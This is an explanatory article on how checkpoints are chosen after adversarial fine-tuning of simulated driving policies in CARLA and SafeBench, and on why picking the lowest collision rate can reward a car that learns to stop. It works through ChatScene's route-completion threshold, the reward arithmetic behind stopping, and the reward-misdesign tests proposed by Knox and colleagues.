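# Choosing a checkpoint after adversarial training of a driving policy, and why the lowest collision rate can reward stopping

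## How a driving policy is trained against adversarial traffic

A driving policy is the trained program that turns what a car senses into steering, throttle and braking. Researchers usually train it in simulation, where crashes do no harm. Some then continue with adversarial training, in which the traffic is designed to make the car fail. They save copies of the policy along the way, called checkpoints, and have to pick one to report. Picking the one with the fewest collisions can reward stopping, because a stopped car rarely hits anything. *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024), a paper on generating dangerous traffic scenes with a language model, reports that the simulated car developed a habit of stopping after long training.

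Most of these policies learn by reinforcement learning. At each time step, the policy receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and gets a number, the reward, that scores what happened next. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole run. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, weather and other traffic. More than 80 per cent of them use model-free methods, in which the policy learns directly from the consequences of its actions, without a separate model of how the traffic will respond.

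### One run in the simulator

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes a test platform of the same name, built on CARLA. In a run on this platform, the car controlled by the policy, called the ego vehicle, follows a route given as a list of waypoints along the road. Suppose it is driving down a straight street behind another car, which is scripted to brake once the ego vehicle comes within a certain distance. ChatScene contains a scenario of this kind. The braking is the triggering event, the dangerous act that the ego vehicle has to reach before the scenario tests anything.

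The policy receives only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the forward speed, the turning speed, and a signal for a vehicle ahead. Xu and colleagues also trained versions that use camera images or a bird's-eye map, but ChatScene uses the four-number version. The policy outputs an acceleration between −3 and 3 and a steering value between −0.3 and 0.3. SafeBench divides a positive acceleration by 3 to get throttle and a negative one by 8 to get braking, so the policy can brake at no more than three eighths of the full range.

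The reward is the sum of seven terms. Forward speed has a weight of 1, so driving faster increases the reward at every step. Steering (weight 5) and sideways acceleration (weight 0.2) are presumably subtracted. The car loses 1 point for a collision, 1 for leaving its lane and 10 for exceeding a speed of 9, presumably in metres per second. Every step also adds a constant 0.1.

The policies that Xu and colleagues trained settled at around 1,500 points per run, and a completed route takes them 17 or 18 seconds. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that also uses SafeBench, sets the simulator to steps of 0.1 seconds. At that step length, 1,500 points comes to between 8 and 9 per step, nearly all of which must be for speed. A collision directly deducts only one point, but it also ends the run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route.

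Runs can also end for other reasons. In MetaDrive, another simulator, a run ends when the car arrives, leaves the road, hits a vehicle, object or person, or runs out of time steps, according to the documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. Some researchers also end a run when the car stands still for too long. *CaRL* (2025) does so when the car has not moved faster than 0.1 metres per second for more than 90 seconds, and *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) does so after 10 seconds below a low-speed threshold. Rewards vary as well. By default, MetaDrive gives one point per metre of progress plus a small bonus for speed, then 10 points for arriving or −5 for a crash.

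The total that training tries to raise is the return. Later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor, set to 0.99 in SafeBench. A reward 100 steps ahead, or ten seconds at the step length above, therefore counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

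Many of the methods train two neural networks. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates the return to expect from a given situation or, in some methods, from a given action in that situation. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated and less likely to repeat those that turn out worse. The policy is given no instructions for handling a braking car, so it learns how to respond from the returns that similar actions produced in earlier runs.

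### Traffic chosen to lower the return

Ordinary traffic, even simulated, contains few emergencies. Xu and colleagues estimate that safety-critical situations occur about once every 30,000 miles on real roads. A policy trained on such traffic gets almost no practice handling emergencies, so adversarial training creates them deliberately. The training process chooses traffic that lowers the ego vehicle's return and updates the policy to raise that return.

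*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a training method called ADV-0, gives the standard formula for this contest:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi \in \Psi}\ J(\pi_\theta, P_\psi), \qquad J(\pi_\theta, P_\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\pi_\theta$ is the driving policy, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside its network.
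- $\psi$ stands for the settings of the adversary, which control how the other road users behave. $\Psi$ is the set of settings that the researchers allow.
- $P_\psi$ describes how the traffic situation changes from one step to the next when the adversary has the settings $\psi$.
- $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the ego vehicle's action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward for that pair, and $T$ is the last step.
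- $\gamma$ is the discount factor from before.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs, since chance plays a part in both the driving and the traffic.
- $J$ is the result, the average return of this policy in this traffic.

The inner minimum in the formula selects the allowed traffic in which a given policy earns the least. The outer maximum then selects the policy whose worst case is best. This is a zero-sum game because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

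If $\Psi$ places no limits on the adversary, it can swerve into the ego vehicle from a metre away, and no policy can learn to avoid that. Ruan and colleagues criticise many existing methods for producing crashes that no braking or steering could have prevented, which leave it unclear whether the policy was at fault. In practice, the adversary's objective is also often narrower than the one in the formula. Many methods choose traffic for its likelihood of causing a collision, while the policy's own reward also covers speed, lane-keeping and smoothness.

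### Fixed scenes and adapting adversaries

Solving the formula directly is usually impractical because a physics simulator does not supply the gradients (the direction in which to adjust each setting) needed to optimise the policy and the traffic together. A common alternative is to search for hard traffic first and then train the policy on it.

ChatScene trains an existing driving policy further, or fine-tunes it, on a fixed set of dangerous scenes. For each type of danger, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five scenario descriptions and turned them into simulator code. They ran 50 simulations of each scenario on each of ten routes, varying speeds and distances, and kept the two that made the existing policy crash and gave it the lowest overall score (a weighted blend of driving measures). This produced 100 scenes per type of danger. They then fine-tuned the policy on the 80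 scenes from the first eight routes for 500 epochs. An epoch in this paper is one simulation of one scene, so each scene came up about six times. The scenes were chosen because they were hard for the policy before fine-tuning, and the procedure does not search for weaknesses the policy has afterwards.

ADV-0 trains the adversary along with the policy. It updates the traffic generator against the current policy, then updates the policy against the new traffic, and repeats. This training can be unstable because the generator may settle on a few unrealistic attacks, or become so aggressive early on that the policy learns nothing useful from failing.

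*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* compares three training setups, averaging results over six learning algorithms and five test environments. Policies trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 32.0 per cent of runs. The crash rate fell to 25.8 per cent with a frozen traffic generator, from which the method still picked the attacks that looked worst for the current policy, and to 24.0 per cent with a generator that kept learning. Repeats of the same training from different random starts varied by two or three percentage points, so letting the generator keep learning added little, but the benefit of having an adversary at all is much clearer. Average route completion also rose across the three setups, from 64.4 to 68.3 to 71.0 per cent.

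### The SafeBench platform

SafeBench lets researchers compare results on a common set of dangers and cars. Its eight scenario types come from a list of typical pre-crash situations by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. In two of them, a pedestrian or cyclist appears unexpectedly, once on a straight road and once during a turn. The others are a lane change around a slow car, using the oncoming lane to pass a blocked one, a crossing car that runs a red light, an unprotected left turn, a right turn into crossing traffic, and a junction without traffic lights. Each type has ten routes that differ in number of lanes, road layout and surroundings.

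Xu and colleagues generated 3,140 test scenes with four different methods and kept the 2,352 that caused collisions for at least two of their four driving policies. The documentation for the Safebench platform describes three modes: training the driving policy on ready-made scenarios, training the scenarios against a ready-made driving policy, and evaluating with both frozen.

ChatScene and ScenePilot both use three of the ready-trained policies, which carry the names of the algorithms behind them:

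- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) learns only from runs by the current policy, and limits how far a single update can move it.
- SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) also reuses stored experience from earlier in training, and favours policies that keep some randomness in their actions. This is the policy that ChatScene and ScenePilot fine-tune.
- TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG) reuses stored experience too, but gives one definite action for each situation. It uses two critics, because a single one tends to overestimate.

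All of them learned to drive in ordinary, non-adversarial traffic in one CARLA town, which took about a day per policy.

Two measurements matter most in what follows. Suppose a policy drives $N$ test runs. Let $c_i$ be 1 if run $i$ includes a collision and 0 if it does not, and let $p_i$ be the share of the planned route that the ego vehicle covers in that run. Then

$$\text{collision rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad \text{route completion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

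If a car crashes in 3 runs out of 40, its collision rate is 0.075, or 7.5 per cent. If it finishes half of its runs and gets 40 per cent of the way in the rest, its route completion is 70 per cent. Papers in this field often include both tables that evaluate hard scenarios, where a higher collision rate is better, and tables that evaluate driving policies, where a lower rate is better.

On the selected SafeBench scenes, the pretrained SAC policy had a collision rate of 82.9 per cent and a route completion of 64.8 per cent. The figures were 78.3 and 67.0 per cent for TD3, and 60.3 and 75.1 per cent for PPO. The collision rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues kept the scenes that made such policies crash. The rates still show how much room there is for fine-tuning to reduce collisions.

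### Why there are many checkpoints, and why one has to be chosen

Training changes the policy a little at a time and has no natural finishing point, so researchers save a copy at regular intervals and test the copies afterwards. Performance tends to go up and down from one copy to the next.

Part of the reason is that every update rests on a small sample of experience, and a change that helps the policy respond to a braking car can make it worse at left turns. The policy also produces its own training data, so when its driving changes, it meets different situations, for which the critic's estimates may be poor. Delavari and colleagues explain that several updates from the same batch of data can shift a policy too far and make training unstable, which is the problem that PPO's limit addresses. An adapting adversary causes further variation by changing the traffic. The reward also differs from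 the collision rate, so the return can rise from one checkpoint to the next because the car drives faster, even if it crashes just as often or more.

The measured collision rate is also noisy. Ruan and colleagues tested their fine-tuned policies on about 40 scenes per scenario type, so one extra crash raises the rate by 2.5 percentage points. If the scenes are treated as a random sample, two checkpoints that would each crash 10 per cent of the time in the long run could easily have measured rates of 5 and 15 per cent.

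A car can run only one policy, and a results table has one number per entry, so an average over all the checkpoints would not describe a car anyone could deploy. ChatScene compared five ways of generating scenes on eight scenario types, which took 40 fine-tuning runs. With a checkpoint every 50 epochs, those runs produced up to 400 candidates for 40 published collision rates. For each run, ChatScene used the checkpoint with the lowest collision rate among the later ones that still completed more than 30 per cent of the route.

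## The selection rule introduced by ChatScene

Zhang and colleagues presented ChatScene at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. They fine-tuned a driving policy mainly to show that the scenes were useful for training as well as testing. In the main text, they write only that they evaluated the policy every 50 epochs and reported the best performance. They give the selection rule and the reason for it in the supplement.

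### Writing the scenes

Asking a language model directly for simulator code often produced programs that would not run or that called functions that did not exist. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a library of short code snippets in Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes. GPT-4 drafted the snippets, and the researchers corrected them by hand. To make a new scenario, the language model writes a description in plain English and splits it into three parts: what the other road user does, where it starts, and what the road looks like. A text-matching model finds the closest snippet for each part, and the snippets together make a complete program.

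In one of the straight-road scenarios, a pedestrian waits behind a bus stop, sprints out in front of the ego vehicle and stops there. In one of the junction scenarios, a car from the left speeds into the junction first and then stops. The example code that GPT-4 received for this kind of behaviour keeps the road user in place for the rest of the run. An ego vehicle that brakes correctly may therefore still have to steer around the stopped pedestrian or car to finish its route.

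The programs specify some parameters as ranges. A typical program draws the other car's speed from a range of 0 to 10, and the distance at which that car reacts to the ego vehicle from a range of 0 to 20 metres. After every ten simulations, the procedure narrows each range to within one standard deviation of the mean of the values that led to crashes. Later simulations therefore produce more crashes to choose from.

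### The fine-tuning experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatScene with four older scene generation methods, starting from SafeBench's SAC policy each time. Learning-to-Collide and AdvSim attack the car by changing where other road users start or how they move. The CARLA Scenario Generator and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization rely more on traffic rules and physical constraints.

For each of the five methods, ChatScene fine-tuned the policy separately on each of the eight scenario types, producing eight specialised policies per method. It tested each policy only on the scenario type used to fine-tune it, such as unprotected left turns. An average over the eight types therefore combines results from eight different policies, none of which had to handle every type.

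Testing used the last two routes of each type, which were left out of training. All five methods supplied test scenes, for a total of about 100 test cases per type. ChatScene supplied 20 of these (five scenarios, two routes, two scenes each), so roughly four fifths of the tests for a ChatScene-trained policy came from methods it had never trained on. This is a strength of the design, because a policy could not do well just by adapting to one method's scenes.

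The two test routes seem to have been easier than the others. Before fine-tuning, the policy crashed in 55.9 per cent of the test runs, while its collision rate across all ten routes ranged from 59.9 per cent on AdvSim's scenes to 82.5 per cent on ChatScene's.

Each entry in SAC's memory of past experience normally records the situation, action, reward and next situation for one step. Crashes become rare as the policy improves, so a single memory would contain very few of them. The fine-tuning therefore used two memories, one holding up to 20,000 entries without a collision and the other up to 200 entries with one.

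Each update used a batch of 512 entries, with 80 per cent (about 410) drawn from the non-collision memory and 20 per cent (about 102) from the collision memory. If the collision memory held fewer than 102 entries, the batch included all of them. When both memories were full, a collision entry had about a one in two chance of being in the next batch, compared with one in fifty for an ordinary entry. The split therefore made a collision entry about 25 times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one, instead of equally likely. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether a collision entry covers only the moment of impact or any step of a run that ended in a crash. If it covers any step, the 200 entries in a full collision memory could come from just a few runs.

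The remaining settings were ordinary for SAC. The policy and its two critics each had a learning rate of 0.0001, and the bonus for randomness in the actions had a weight of 0.01.

### The stopping strategy and the rule

The supplement mentions the stopping strategy in one sentence, as something Zhang and colleagues noticed while evaluating the fine-tuned policies. It does not report how many of the 40 fine-tuning runs were affected, at which epoch stopping began, or how the behavior varied by scenario type or source of scenes. It also does not define stopping, so it is unclear whether the car never set off, halted halfway, or braked at the first sign of another vehicle and never moved again.

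Their response was to change how they chose the checkpoint. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune the policy for 500 epochs.
2. Take the checkpoints after epoch 100, at intervals of 50 epochs.
3. Measure the collision rate and the route completion of each one.
4. Discard every checkpoint with a route completion of 0.3 or less.
5. Report the checkpoint with the lowest collision rate among those that remain.

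In symbols, with $c_k$ for the collision rate and $p_k$ for the route completion of the checkpoint at epoch $k$, the rule selects

$$k^* = \arg\min_{k \in K,\; p_k > 0.3} c_k, \qquad K = \{150, 200, \dots, 500\}$$

The set $K$ is the checkpoint window, and 0.3 is the completion threshold. The wording does not make clear whether the window includes epoch 100, so the window could hold eight or nine checkpoints per run.

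Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checkpoint at epoch 200 crashes in 9 per cent of runs and completes 88 per cent of the route. At epoch 350 the figures are 4 and 55 per cent, and at epoch 500 they are 0 and 12 per cent. Choosing by collision rate alone would select the checkpoint from epoch 500. The rule excludes that checkpoint because its route completion is below 30 per cent, and selects the one from epoch 350 instead. The drop in route completion from 88 to 55 per cent doesn't affect the choice, because both values are above the threshold.

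ChatScene explains the choice of 0.3 by saying that the adversarial events typically happen after the car has covered 30 per cent of the route. A car that stops before then may never trigger the event, so a run without a crash doesn't show that the car can handle it. Zhang and colleagues publish no measurements of where on the routes the events occur, and whether 0.3 is high enough is a separate question.

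The rule also doesn't specify what to do when every checkpoint in a run falls below the threshold, or how to break ties, which are likely when several checkpoints have few or no collisions. Zhang and colleagues don't mention separate validation scenes for choosing a checkpoint.

### ChatScene's results

The table gives the collision rates, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues report on the two test routes. Each column after the first shows the result of fine-tuning on one method's scenes.

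| Scenario type | Before | Learning-to-Collide | AdvSim | CARLA Scenario Generator | Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist, straight road | 48 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 14 | 3 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist, turning | 39 | 22 | 5 | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Lane change | 58 | 51 | 53 | 39 | 30 | 11 |
| Passing a blocked lane | 59 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Car running a red light | 69 | 29 | 22 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
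| Unprotected left turn | 67 | 0 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 10 |
| Right turn | 46 | 37 | 41 | 19 | 23 | 1 |
| Junction without lights | 60 | 14 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| **Average** | **55.9** | **21.0** | **21.6** | **17.6** | **13.5** | **4.3** |

Fine-tuning on ChatScene's scenes cut the average collision rate from 55.9 to 4.3 per cent, while the four rival methods cut it to between 13.5 and 21.6 per cent. The "9% reduction" in the paper's abstract is the gap of about nine percentage points between ChatScene and the best rival. Over about 800 test runs, that is roughly 34 crashes against 108, far too large a difference to be chance variation between test runs. But Zhang and colleagues did not report repeating the training from different random starts, so the table does not show how much the figures would vary between training runs.

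The harder a method's scenes were for the SAC policy before fine-tuning, the lower the average collision rate was after fine-tuning. The policy initially crashed most often on ChatScene's scenes, followed by those of Adversarial Trajectory Optimization, the CARLA Scenario Generator, Learning-to-Collide and AdvSim. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the first two sets were almost equally hard (82.5 and 81.4 per cent) but led to very different results. ChatScene's scenes were also much more varied, with five scenarios per type compared with one for each of the other methods.

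Varied and difficult practice may well have taught the policy to avoid crashes. Scenes that cause more crashes could also give it a stronger incentive to stop, and collision rates alone cannot separate the two explanations. Route completion would help, but this table does not include it. Zhang and colleagues measured it to apply the rule, and elsewhere in the paper they report that SafeBench's three ready-trained policies completed an average of 54.4 per cent of the route on ChatScene's scenes before any fine-tuning. For the selected checkpoints, readers know only that route completion was above 30 per cent.

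The table's only other measure is the overall score, where higher is better and whose ten components include collision rate and route completion. It rose from 0.632 before fine-tuning to 0.905 with ChatScene's scenes, and to between 0.806 and 0.864 with the others. This suggests that most of the selected policies had not simply stopped driving, but the score is weak evidence about anything other than collisions because fewer collisions raise it directly.

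At the junction without traffic lights, the ChatScene-trained policy had no collisions, yet its overall score was only 0.862. The policy trained on Adversarial Trajectory Optimization crashed in 9 per cent of the runs and still scored higher, at 0.915. In the scenario type where cars pass a blocked lane, the three policies with no collisions scored between 0.955 and 0.958. Something other than collisions must have lowered the ChatScene-trained policy's score at the junction. Frequent halting could explain it, since it lowers route completion and wastes time, but so could running lights, leaving the lane or driving jerkily, and we can't tell which without the separate measures.

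### ScenePilot's version of the experiment

ScenePilot (Ruan et al., ICML 2026) trains an adversary to create situations in which the driving policy fails even though a crash is physically avoidable. It trains on each route for 3,000 runs and keeps the ten most dangerous, which gives 100 scenes per scenario type. By ScenePilot's measure, ChatScene's scenes contain a larger share of moments when no braking or steering could prevent the crash, even excluding the last 0.8 seconds before impact.

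They copied ChatScene's fine-tuning procedure almost exactly, with the same starting policy, number of epochs (500), learning rates, two memories, batches, and split into eight training routes and two test routes. They add that if a batch has too few collision entries, non-collision entries fill the gap.

ScenePilot also adopted ChatScene's checkpoint rule, with the same window, threshold and reason for the threshold. It warns that overly long fine-tuning "may induce" a "degenerate stopping strategy", and it does not report seeing this in its own runs. ScenePilot therefore shows that other researchers took the problem seriously enough to guard against it, but it adds no second observation of a car that learned to stop.

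The test set was smaller than ChatScene's, with about 40 cases per type. These are the collision rates in per cent:

| Scenario type | Before | After ChatScene's scenes | After ScenePilot's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist, straight road | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist, turning | 85 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Lane change | 77.5 | 55 | 12.5 |
| Passing a blocked lane | 94 | 0 | 0 |
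| Car running a red light | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Unprotected left turn | 85 | 40 | 7.5 |
| Right turn | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction without lights | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **85.4** | **13.4** | **7.2** |

ChatScene's scenes look less effective here than in the original paper, where they reduced the collision rate to 4.3 per cent. The results are not directly comparable because the test scenes differ. The starting policy crashed in 85.4 per cent of runs here and 55.9 per cent in the original paper.

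ScenePilot's lead comes entirely from lane changes and unprotected left turns. On the other six types, the policies trained on ChatScene's scenes crashed in about 2 per cent of runs on average, and those trained on ScenePilot's in about 6 per cent. The averages over all types, 7.2 per cent for ScenePilot and 13.4 per cent for ChatScene, support the claim that ScenePilot's scenes are better training material overall, but a reader who cares mostly about pedestrians would draw the opposite conclusion.

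Seven of the 16 collision rates after fine-tuning are exactly zero. A policy that crashes 7 per cent of the time in the long run would still have about a one in twenty chance of no collisions in 40 test cases. A car that never moved would also usually score zero. The overall scores for these seven policies are high, between 0.918 and 0.948, but Ruan and colleagues do not report route completion for the selected checkpoints. They also do not report which epochs those checkpoints came from or how many candidates the threshold removed, so a reader cannot tell whether the threshold changed any of the published results.

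### Other papers

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 that use ChatScene's rule found only ScenePilot. The search may have missed others, because papers often leave out how they selected a checkpoint or describe it only in an appendix.

One candidate is ScenGE, a scene generator that Liu, Guo and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. It uses a language model to generate a threat, then rearranges the surrounding traffic to block the ego vehicle's view and escape routes. The researchers fine-tuned a SAC policy for 500 epochs with the same learning rate and division of routes. They state no rule for choosing a checkpoint.

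Liu and colleagues report average collision rates of 21.0, 21.6, 17.6, 13.5 and 4.3 per cent for the five older methods and 3.1 per cent for their own. The older methods' collision rates and overall scores match ChatScene's published figures to the last digit, so Liu and colleagues very probably took them from there. If so, the older figures come from checkpoints chosen by ChatScene's rule, but nobody outside the project knows how the checkpoint for the new figure was chosen. The difference between 4.3 and 3.1 per cent is small enough for the choice of checkpoint to matter.

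This paper also doesn't report route completion after fine-tuning, but it does compare the model's path with recorded real-world driving. Liu and colleagues selected 140 segments with hidden risks, such as a pedestrian standing by the road. The fine-tuned model came 21.7 per cent closer to the recorded path than the original model. A stopped car would usually end up far from that path, so the result is some evidence that this particular model kept driving.

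*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a similar rule for driving models that combine images and language. After every epoch, the procedure evaluates the new checkpoint on a fixed development set and rejects it if its rate of unnecessary braking is more than 0.05 above that of the model before training. It then picks the best performer among the remaining checkpoints. Like ChatScene's rule, this one excludes unacceptable checkpoints before optimising a single measure, but it limits unnecessary braking directly and sets that limit relative to the model's behaviour before training.

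## Why adversarial training can teach a car to stop

A car that stands still earns little or no reward, so training should lead a policy to stop only if driving on has an even lower expected reward.

### When stopping pays

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a triggering event, such as a pedestrian about to step into the road. Let $A$ be the reward the car can still earn beyond the event, $P$ the penalty for a collision, and $c$ the chance that the car crashes if it drives on with its present skill. A crash ends the run, so the car collects $A$ only if it gets past the event. For now, leave out discounting and count standing still as worth nothing. The reward earned so far is the same either way and drops out of the comparison:

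$$V_{\text{drive}} = (1-c)A - cP, \qquad V_{\text{stop}} = 0$$

Stopping is the better choice when $V_{\text{drive}}$ is negative, which happens when

$$c > \frac{A}{A+P}$$

With illustrative values of $A = 70$ and $P = 100$, the limit is 70/170, or about 0.41. A policy that crashes 56 per cent of the time would average 0.44 × 70 − 0.56 × 100 = −25.2 points from driving on, so it does better by stopping. A policy that crashes 10 per cent of the time would average 63 − 10 = 53 points, so it does better by driving. The reward is the same in both cases, and only the policy's skill relative to the traffic differs. A policy that could brake, let the pedestrian pass and drive on would have a low $c$, so it would score better by doing that than by stopping for good.

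Discounting makes stopping more attractive because the crash is close and most of the reward is further away. Suppose the 70 points are spread evenly over the next 100 steps, and any crash happens immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 70 points are worth about 44 now, and the limit falls from 0.41 to 0.31. If the 70 points are instead a single bonus for arriving after 100 steps, they are worth about 26 now, and the limit falls to 0.20.

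A penalty for lost time works the other way. If standing still costs $L$ points in total, stopping pays only when

$$c > \frac{A+L}{A+P}$$

With $L = 30$ the limit rises to 0.59, and the policy that crashes 56 per cent of the time does better by driving on than by stopping. But if $L$ is larger than $P$, a car facing a blocked road loses less by crashing at once than by waiting. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the driving simulator highway-env, rules out negative rewards in most of its environments because they can encourage a policy to end a run early by crashing.

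### Applying the test to SafeBench

Under the SafeBench reward that Xu and colleagues list, a car travelling at 8 metres per second earns 8 points in each 0.1-second step. It covers 0.8 metres in that step, so it earns 10 points per metre, and this rate is the same at any speed. The one-point collision penalty therefore equals the reward for driving 10 centimetres.

A stopped car still collects the constant 0.1 per step. Even if it stood there forever, discounting would limit the total to 10 points. Now suppose the triggering event lies 30 per cent of the way along a route worth 1,500 points. The 1,050 points beyond it are worth about 600 after discounting, and the limit becomes

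$$\frac{600 - 10}{600 + 1} \approx 0.98$$

Stopping would yield more reward than driving only if a crash were almost certain, assuming a crash ends the run. SafeBench builds on an older driving environment, gym-carla, and a copy of gym-carla's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists a collision among the events that end a run.

Before fine-tuning, SafeBench's SAC policy crashed on 82.5 per cent of ChatScene's scenes. That is below 98 per cent, so on average the policy still had more to gain by driving than by stopping. Yet Zhang and colleagues noticed the car stopping after long fine-tuning, and the size of the penalty does not explain it.

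The reward used in training may have differed from the one in SafeBench's appendix. The paper's main text mentions a bonus for following the route and a penalty for energy use, neither of which is in the appendix's list of weights, and the fine-tuning may have used other values. If the appendix's weights do apply, two explanations for the stopping remain. In some scenes the chance of a crash may really have been close to 1, for example where a pedestrian stays in the road and the policy has never learned to steer around anyone. Or the critic may have underestimated the value of driving on, which could teach the policy to stop because training follows the critic's estimates rather than the true values.

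### Checking a reward with three trips

Researchers can make a similar calculation before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes comparing the total reward for three imaginary trips: one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway, one where it stays parked, and one where it arrives. Almost anyone would rank crashing worst and arriving best, so a reward that ranks them differently is flawed, whatever learning algorithm is used with it.

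Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they had enough information to compare the total reward for crashing halfway through a trip with the total for staying parked. Seven of those nine reward functions gave a higher total for crashing.

The other two ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues applied a stricter test. They calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip and $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, the balance point satisfies

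$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

This is the stopping inequality applied to a whole trip, with $1-p$ in place of $c$ and the crash happening halfway through. Knox and colleagues then converted $p$ into kilometres per collision, counting half a trip's distance for each crash.

If the reward is proportional to progress and staying parked earns nothing, driving and parking earn the same when the distance per crash, measured in full trips, equals the collision penalty divided by the reward for a full trip. With a penalty of 100 and a reward of 70 per trip, driving breaks even at about one crash every 1.4 trips and earns more than parking if crashes are any rarer. Lowering the break-even rate to one crash per 1,000 trips would take a penalty of 70,000.

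None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would still favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a driver does. One of the nine came from a racing game, which they say should not be held to real-world standards. SafeBench came out after this survey, but its reward would also fail the first test. A car that crashed halfway would collect about 750 points, and a parked car earning 0.1 per step would need more than 12 minutes to match that.

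Raising the penalty, which these results might suggest, may teach a policy that still drives badly not to move, as Knox and colleagues discuss. The stopping inequality gives the same result. With a penalty of 70,000 and 70 points left to earn, stopping has the higher expected return once the chance of a crash exceeds one in a thousand, and every policy's chance is higher than that early in training.

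They reply that the better a policy drives, the larger the crash penalty can be before it learns to stop. If driving without a crash earns 70 points more than stopping, a policy that crashes 56 per cent of the time keeps driving only if the penalty is below 55. For a policy that crashes 10 per cent of the time, the limit is 630. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

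Before adversarial fine-tuning, the policy is competent in ordinary traffic, and its reward suits its skill there. The training then replaces that traffic with scenes in which the policy usually crashes but keeps the collision penalty the same, so the reward may no longer suit the policy's skill.

### Scenes with no escape

Some adversarial scenes are harder than any amount of skill can handle. Suppose a share $u$ of the scenes leads to a crash whatever the car does once the event has begun, and the policy cannot recognise these scenes in advance. If it crashes in a share $c_0$ of the remaining scenes, its overall chance of a crash is

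$$c = u + (1-u)\,c_0$$

Training can reduce $c_0$, the crash rate in solvable scenes, but it cannot bring the overall crash rate $c$ below $u$, the share of scenes that are unsolvable. With the illustrative limit of $c = 0.41$, a policy that crashes in 10 per cent of solvable scenes would do better by stopping once about 35 per cent of all scenes were unsolvable.

The policy also cannot learn evasion from unsolvable scenes. If braking, swerving and driving on all end in the same crash, the actor has no difference in return to learn from. Stopping before the event begins does give a different return, at least in scenes where the other road user moves only once the ego vehicle comes near, so the only useful thing the policy can learn from those scenes is to stay away.

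This could matter for ChatScene, because Ruan and colleagues found a larger share of unavoidable moments in its scenes than in their own. They did not test whether those moments caused the stopping.

### Other possible causes

The causes below are hypotheses. They fit what researchers know about the training, but none of the experiments discussed in this section isolates any of them.

The first is the large share of collisions in the training batches. When both of ChatScene's memories are full, a collision entry is about 25 times as likely to enter a batch as an ordinary one. Suppose two situations look identical to the policy, and one ends in a crash while the other does not. The critic learns an average of the two outcomes, and the batches give the crash 25 times the weight. If the true chance of a crash is $c$, the critic sees something closer to

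$$c' = \frac{25c}{25c + (1-c)}$$

A true crash chance of 10 per cent would look like 74 per cent. Under SafeBench's reward, stopping would start to look worthwhile at a true chance of about two thirds instead of 98 per cent. The SAC policy's initial crash rate of 82.5 per cent is above that lower threshold. The calculation is rough because it treats the approach to the event as a single decision and assumes that the critic cannot tell the two situations apart. The weighting would also be weaker while the memories were filling up. Still, the calculation shows how a policy could learn to stop under a reward that favours driving.

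Poor perception makes this worse. Only one of the policy's four inputs describes other road users. It signals a vehicle ahead, which in gym-carla means one within a safety margin. The inputs don't cover a car approaching from the side and may not cover pedestrians. A policy that can't tell a dangerous street from a safe one has to treat them alike, so it may slow down or stop on both.

ChatScene reports that after fine-tuning, the policy crashed in only 3 per cent of the runs with a pedestrian or cyclist on a straight road. Either the signal registers pedestrians, or the policy avoided hitting them without detecting them, perhaps by driving slowly everywhere.

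Xu and colleagues compared different inputs for driving policies without adversarial fine-tuning. Adding a bird's-eye map reduced the PPO policy's collision rate from 60.3 to 41.6 per cent, but the SAC policy's only from 82.9 to 78.2 per cent. The PPO policy was also slower with the map, taking 30.7 seconds on average to complete a route, compared with 18.0 seconds without it.

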